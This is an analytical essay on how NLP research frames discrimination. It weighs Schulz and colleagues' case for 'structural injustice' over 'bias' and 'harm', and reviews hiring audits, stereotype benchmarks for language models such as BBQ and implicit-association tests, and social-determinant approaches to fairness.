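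*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) examined the effect of a job advertisement's wording by having six models play job seekers. When the advertisement used subtly exclusionary language, simulated Black applicants, both men and women, expressed the least interest in the job, at about 6.8 out of 10. This is evidence of how the models portray applicants, and only an experiment with real job seekers could show whether the wording deters them.

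Removing names would not make all applications equal either. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers can infer gender from other signals in a résumé, including its language. Résumés now also differ in whether the applicant used AI to write them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models preferred résumés they had written to ones written by people, with a bias of 67% to 82%, even when the quality was similar. A model that treated every name alike could still favour applicants who used the same model as the employer.

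Hiring audits usually use invented applicants who never start work, so the audits also cannot test which hires an employer later records as successes. If the hospital's managers rated speakers of African American English as unfairly as its recruiters did, a fair model would again look less accurate than a prejudiced one when measured against those ratings.

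## How the named cause shapes the research agenda

Even when a hiring model treats two groups alike, capable people in one group can have a third of the others' chances if the advertisement and an unnecessary degree requirement have already kept many of them out of the applicant pool. A researcher who blamed the model has nothing left to study once it treats the groups alike, while one who blamed the advertisement and the requirement still has most of the work to do. Schulz and colleagues think that NLP researchers usually stop too early in this way, and they partly blame the words "bias" and "harm". They prefer "injustice" as the central term. Their criticism of the two words is mostly sound, but there is little evidence that the words narrow the research.

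### Bias, harm and injustice

Schulz and colleagues point out that a bias does not by itself show that anyone was wronged, so a researcher who finds one still has to explain who was wronged and how. This is clearly true when "bias" means a measured difference, such as an association score. The word can also have an ethical sense, since Friedman and Nissenbaum defined biased systems as ones that discriminate *unfairly*. A problem arises when authors use the ethical sense in their introduction and then measure a difference without arguing that it is unfair.

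They also argue that harm alone does not amount to discrimination. A falling coconut or a lawful punishment can harm a person without wronging them. Few NLP researchers would disagree, and the usual definition of an allocational harm already includes the word "unfairly". But the point does count against papers that call a stereotype "harmful" without further argument.

Schulz and colleagues also argue that discrimination can occur without harm, but their example is weak. It concerns Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour cleaning up toxic content for ChatGPT. They write that this is good pay locally, which makes economic harm hard to show, and that the work would be unjust even if it did no psychological damage, because the practice grew out of colonial exploitation. They give no wage figures, and in this passage they place the workers in Angola. They also concede that such work can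 cause psychological harm, and workers whom Billy Perrigo interviewed for *Time* in 2023 described such harm. Because the case probably involves harm, it cannot show that discrimination can occur without it. The case also looks more like exploitation than discrimination, unless one compares the workers with better-paid people who do the same job elsewhere.

The conclusion holds despite the weak example, because a clearer one supports it. Suppose the applicant whom the hospital's program ranked 140th had accepted a better job that same morning. The low rank would not have harmed the applicant, but the program would still have treated the letter unfairly because of its dialect. Calling unfair treatment itself a harm would make "harm" mean "injustice", and the dispute would then be about words.

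The Kenyan case does support a narrower point about remedies. Free therapy or a yoga retreat would be enough if psychological harm were the whole problem, but Schulz and colleagues object that neither would change the unjust practices behind the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, states that the company works only with data-work platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. Fair pay goes further than therapy because it changes the terms of the work, but the buyer still decides what is fair.

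Schulz and colleagues replace the concept of harm with one drawn from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. In her account, a social structure is a network of positions and relations that people's practices create. Structural injustice occurs when those practices "distort our understanding of what is valuable" or organise people in ways that are unjust, harmful or wrong, for instance by distributing resources unjustly. The injustice is *systemic* when a self-reinforcing, adaptive system maintains the structure and shapes people to conform to it.

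The hospital fits this description closely. Recruiters mistake a dialect feature, the habitual "be", for carelessness, which distorts their idea of a good applicant. The people they hire supply the training data for next year's program, so the practice reinforces itself. Applicants who learn to avoid the habitual "be" have adapted to the structure. Nobody needs to be personally prejudiced for this to happen, and most of it would still happen if the hospital stopped using the program.

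A weakness of Haslanger's definition as a replacement is that it lists "harmful" and "wrong" among the things that make a structure unjust, so researchers need a further standard to judge whether a given practice is unjust. Schulz and colleagues supply one, a deliberately thin idea of democracy in which everyone has equal rights and equal opportunities to take part. This standard will settle clear cases, but people who accept it can still disagree about whether a hiring program should ignore race or correct for past exclusion. Haslanger's concept mainly adds a list of places to look, including the production of a system and the practices around it.

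It also covers harm done by accurate systems, such as face recognition that helps the police watch some people more closely than others. Schulz and colleagues call such systems inherently unjust because they categorise people by facial features. This seems too strong, since a phone can check whether its owner is holding it without sorting anyone into a group. The injustice in the police example depends heavily on who uses the system and whom they use it on.

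### History, objectivity and policy

Elsafoury and Abercrombie (2023), in *On the Origins of Bias in NLP*, trace the biases of language systems to 500 years of racism, sexism and homophobia. They borrow Ruha Benjamin's term "the New Jim Code" for new technologies that reproduce existing inequities while seeming more objective than the old discriminatory systems. They name five sources of bias: a lack of context, creativity, accountability, diversity and public awareness. They then assign each technical source listed by Shah and colleagues and by Hovy and Prabhumoye to one or more of these five.

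Low pay gives annotators a reason to hurry, which lowers the quality of their labels. A form that offers only two genders prevents annotators from recording any other, and they often have no way to report the problem to the form's designer. Researchers could test both claims by randomly varying the pay or the form.

Other links are too general to test. Elsafoury and Abercrombie list lack of context as a cause of all five technical sources of bias, and lack of creativity as a cause of four. An explanation that fits every fault cannot account for differences between systems. History can explain why a stereotype exists, for example, but that alone does not explain why the 200 sentiment programs showed different levels of bias when their builders all received the same training data.

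Elsafoury and Abercrombie conclude that "the only way to fix" bias in NLP is to address the social problems behind it and bring social scientists into the work. They recommend mixed research teams, better teaching, government auditors and museum exhibitions, but they also propose a technical remedy, which is to hold competitions to build models whose training objectives do not amplify social biases. They worry that their paper could discourage quantitative research by making it seem daunting.

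Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021), in *Disembodied Machine Learning*, question whether a system could be free of bias. They draw on Donna Haraway, a scholar of science and technology, who called claiming a view from nowhere a "God trick". Even the standard labels for English parts of speech depend on a linguistic theory that suits some varieties of English better than others. Datasets for text simplification mark words as "difficult", although a word that is hard for a language learner may be easy for a dyslexic reader. Because people make such choices at every stage, Waseem and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to mitigate bias in general, and think debiasing corrects only a fraction of it.

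This argument uses "bias" for any choice made from a particular standpoint. Nobody can remove bias in that sense, but that doesn't mean nobody can remove a gap in error rates. Somebody has to decide what counts as an offensive tweet, and one such decision led to five times as many false alarms for African American English as for white-aligned English. A developer could narrow that gap without a neutral point of view. The argument is more useful as a guide to what researchers should record, such as who the annotators were and where they disagreed.

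Schulz and colleagues make a similar argument about politics. People can easily agree on what makes an automatic door safe, but they disagree about what counts as discrimination. If a company treats discrimination as another safety fault, it decides a public question privately and then applies its answer on a very large scale. Schulz and colleagues cite Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses, whose *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), a report for the campaign group European Digital Rights, criticises regulation for also treating discriminatory systems as faulty designs that companies can correct to comply with the law.

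New York's hiring law gives some support to this worry, because an employer can publish a perfect impact ratio while its advertisement and degree requirement keep out the same people as before. Without a narrow audit, though, there may be no audit at all, and campaigners can at least argue about a published ratio.

### In defence of technical work

Engineers who study discrimination have good reasons to work on models. They can change a training objective quickly, but they can't change the history of American schooling. A remedy also doesn't have to remove the original cause. Dixon and colleagues reduced a classifier's false alarms on comments containing the word "gay" by adding harmless text to the training data, even though the imbalance in that data came from people using the word as an insult. If they had waited for people to stop using the insult, the classifier would have kept flagging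 harmless comments.

Measurement can also expose injustice that would otherwise be hard to prove. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that investigators can test an algorithm in ways they cannot test a person, for example by changing one fact about an applicant and running it again. In *Roles for Computing in Social Change* (2020), Rediet Abebe and colleagues wrote that computing can help diagnose problems and show the limits of technical remedies. The hiring audits diagnose bias, while Gonen and Goldberg's tests of debiased embeddings used entirely technical methods to show the limits of a technical remedy. Schulz and colleagues also rely on counting to show that the field is too technical.

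They reply to the engineers that one person's job should not set the standards for a whole field. They take questions from Blodgett and colleagues, including how communities become aware of language systems and whether those communities resist them. An engineer's training does not prepare anyone to answer these questions, so the field needs people who can. The reply is convincing about what the field should include, but it doesn't show that an engineer who improves a classifier is doing the wrong work, or that fewer debiasing papers would lead to more interviews with the people the systems affect.

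Schulz and colleagues make the stronger claim that years of heavy investment have produced no technical solutions. They suggest that researchers have failed because they wrongly treat the problem as purely technological. Failure alone is poor evidence for this, since people may also fail to solve a problem they understand well. Employers still discriminate after decades of laws and campaigns, but few would conclude that those efforts were based on a misunderstanding. Whether technical work has in fact failed depends on what counts as success, and recent tests of language models have produced two quite different answers.

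### Models that pass one stereotype test and fail another

Many questions on BBQ, a benchmark for stereotyped answers, cannot be answered from the passage provided, and the correct reply is to say so. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 answered 98% of these ambiguous questions correctly and showed little bias on two other standard tests.

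Smaller models do less well. A UK government page on the *BBQ* benchmark gives GPT-4o mini an accuracy of 76.6% over 3,680 questions in July 2025. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID, 2026) lists 90.4% for GPT-5 nano. Accuracy is a rough guide to prejudice, because it also falls when a model makes mistakes that contradict a stereotype or is too cautious to give an answer that the passage contains.

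Developers have not settled on one test for bias. Anthropic still ran BBQ on its September 2026 model, and in June it described its new models' results on bias and integrity as similar to those of earlier models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists a single bias evaluation, of "first-person fairness", which concerns how a chatbot treats its own users. A company comparing the two developers' models would therefore have to run the same tests on both itself.

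Bai and colleagues suspected that a model could learn to avoid open stereotypes and keep subtler ones, as people do. They adapted the Implicit Association Test into a prompt. The model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two names or group labels beside each. For a test of gender and school subjects, let $N(s, X)$ be the number of words from category $X$ that the model pairs with $s$. The score is

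$$\frac{N(\text{girl}, \text{arts})}{N(\text{girl}, \text{arts}) + N(\text{girl}, \text{science})} + \frac{N(\text{boy}, \text{science})}{N(\text{boy}, \text{arts}) + N(\text{boy}, \text{science})} - 1$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no association. In one typical answer, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, for a score of $5/7 + 5/7 - 1 = 0.43$. In another, it assigned "white" to all eight pleasant words and "black" to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1.

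Bai and colleagues ran word association tests on eight models that had been through post-training, and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Apsel and Jones report that the figure was 15 in the version published in 2025. Bai and colleagues also gave the models small decisions to make. For example, a model might write profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then say which of them should run a workshop on weddings and which should run one on management. The decisions were less biased than the word associations, but still disadvantaged the stereotyped group in most topics. The models refused to decide in about 20% of cases.

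These tests show that a good BBQ score does not prove a model is even-handed, but they are less clear about how much prejudice remains. The prompt requires the model to choose a name for every word, with no option to say that neither fits. A model with only a slight lean may then give the same answer every time, much as the captioning program turned a 70% majority into 100%. A model could also give the stereotyped answer because the exercise resembles a puzzle with the stereotype as its expected solution.

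The decisions are better evidence because people might act on them and because the word scores predicted them better than embedding measurements did. But each question requires the model to assign one role to each person, so it cannot treat the two alike in a single answer. Later hiring audits, in which a model could accept both applicants, often found a preference for Black applicants. GPT-4's tendency to suggest the secretarial job for the Black candidate and the executive job for the White one therefore does not predict how a current model will screen real applications.

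The bias a model shows can also depend on whether it reasons before it answers. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations when prompted to question them. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word association test for 15 stereotypes, with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before the final answer).

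| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1; o3 with reasoning) | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning removed about two thirds of the measured bias in the OpenAI and Claude models and almost none in the others. The Claude result is more informative than the OpenAI result because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, whereas they had to compare two different OpenAI models.

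Apsel and Jones then tested words whose associations have nothing to do with social groups. "Cause" usually appears near bad things and "restore" near good ones, though people rate both words as neutral. Reasoning did not weaken these associations. Apsel and Jones therefore suspect that reasoning brings in values from post-training, which cover stereotypes about people but not the associations of ordinary verbs. They acknowledge that the models may only have become better at this particular test.

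The claim that there are no technical solutions is too sweeping. Developers can now make some models answer nearly all ambiguous stereotype questions correctly, and a setting that uses some extra computing can sharply reduce bias on a subtler measure. Neither result shows that a model will treat people fairly in an untested task, and technical work on the model does not change the advertisement or the degree requirement.

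### Vocabulary or rewards

Schulz and colleagues argue that technical vocabulary reflects and reproduces the technical view of discrimination. Their review shows that technical vocabulary and technical remedies occur together. If the vocabulary also influences the research, authors who learn to explain discrimination more fully can be expected to look for other kinds of remedy.

The sample gives some reason to doubt that the cause a paper names shapes its research. Papers that used the term "fairness" explained their ethical claims better than those that used "bias" or "harm", but nearly all of them focused on mathematical definitions of fairness and ignored the social processes involved. Ahn and colleagues explained why a stereotyped model causes representational harm, then proposed a new distillation method.

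Researchers can also change their vocabulary without changing their methods much. Ferrara uses "structural" in a broad technical sense, for any setting where relationships between people or things affect the outcome, including social networks, road networks and rankings. This leads to useful questions, such as whether a route planner deprives local shops of customers by sending pedestrians elsewhere. Ferrara answers them with algorithms and statistical tests. An NLP researcher could likewise adopt the term "structural injustice" and continue to work on debiasing.

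Professional rewards may explain both the vocabulary researchers use and the remedies they propose. A debiasing paper reports a number that other researchers can try to beat, while a study of how a hospital uses its rankings needs months of access and may produce no numerical result. In their conclusion, Schulz and colleagues acknowledge the pressure to publish, win funding and get papers into conferences, as well as the commercial constraints on researchers in industry.

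*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences. Only 15% connected their project to a societal need, and 1% discussed possible negative effects. The papers mostly justified their work by citing qualities such as performance, efficiency and novelty. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues, analysed 78,187 NLP publications and found that industry presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022.

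Neither study shows that these rewards determine how researchers explain discrimination. The first covers machine learning papers in general, and citations show what other researchers found useful, which may differ from what reviewers demand. The second measures presence rather than influence. Bolukbasi and colleagues published their repair for word embeddings in 2016, before the steep growth, so the growth may have helped sustain the technical approach but cannot have started it. Access to data is another plausible influence. In the papers Ghosh and Wilson reviewed, the most common reason authors gave for studying gender was convenience.

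Researchers could separate these influences using existing material. They could record each author's employer and funders for the fifty papers from 2022, and check whether authors without industry ties proposed different remedies. They could also compare papers from before and after a conference began to require an explanation of harm. If the explanations improved but the remedies stayed the same, changing funding and peer review would be more promising than changing vocabulary.

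### Studies that start from people and places

A social framing leads researchers to studies they would not think of if they were only looking for faults in a model. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) looks beyond system performance to how Black Americans experience AI writing tools in their daily lives. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* proposes a general method for such work. Researchers identify everyone with a stake in a dataset, from the people who produced it to those it describes, and ask who is included, who is left out and who could gain power from the research. They then study the setting with representatives of each group. If they cannot reach those people, they write a "data biography" that records who collected the data, when and why.

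*Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025) trained classifiers to mark gendered and gender-biased language in the University of Edinburgh's archive catalogue descriptions, such as a generalisation that assumes a computer scientist is a man. Information and heritage professionals reviewed the classifiers in a workshop and saw some value in them for managing bias. The study nevertheless concluded that bias depends on context, that a correction can favour one community while harming another, and that some bias is inevitable. The researchers still built a model, but explaining bias as a social problem changed its purpose. The resulting tool draws attention to biased descriptions and leaves the decision to an archivist.

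In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) observe that fairness research mostly compares groups defined by race, sex or age. To quantify structural injustice, they want it to measure *social determinants* as well. A social determinant must describe a place, institution or policy instead of a person, and social forces must largely explain why it differs from place to place. If it is an average over people, the group's boundaries must have been drawn independently of the characteristics being measured. School funding per pupil qualifies, but a postcode does not, because it is only a label and nobody can improve it.

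Comparisons between groups miss differences within them. In census data, the median annual income of African American women in California was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Tang and colleagues also examined about 54,000 breast screening records from one American healthcare system. White women in poorer areas had their first screening on average more than three years later than White women in richer areas, although the same guideline applied to all of them. In a simulation, giving the poorer region the richer region's screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings. Tang and colleagues make no causal claim about the barriers behind the delay.

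Tang and colleagues look for social conditions that somebody could change, whereas the usual fairness tests aim to make a model's results independent of an attribute. This is their reply to the objection that a social determinant is just another attribute to add to those tests. Their approach also answers the complaint that social explanations are too vague to test, at least for conditions that vary between places, but it will not detect a language ideology that recruiters share everywhere.

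None of their examples comes from NLP, but Gururangan and colleagues had already done something similar when they compared a text filter's scores with the wealth, education and location of the areas around American high schools. Adding the schools' funding per pupil to this comparison would show whether funding accounts for part of the difference in scores. A school board can change that funding even if no developer changes the filter.
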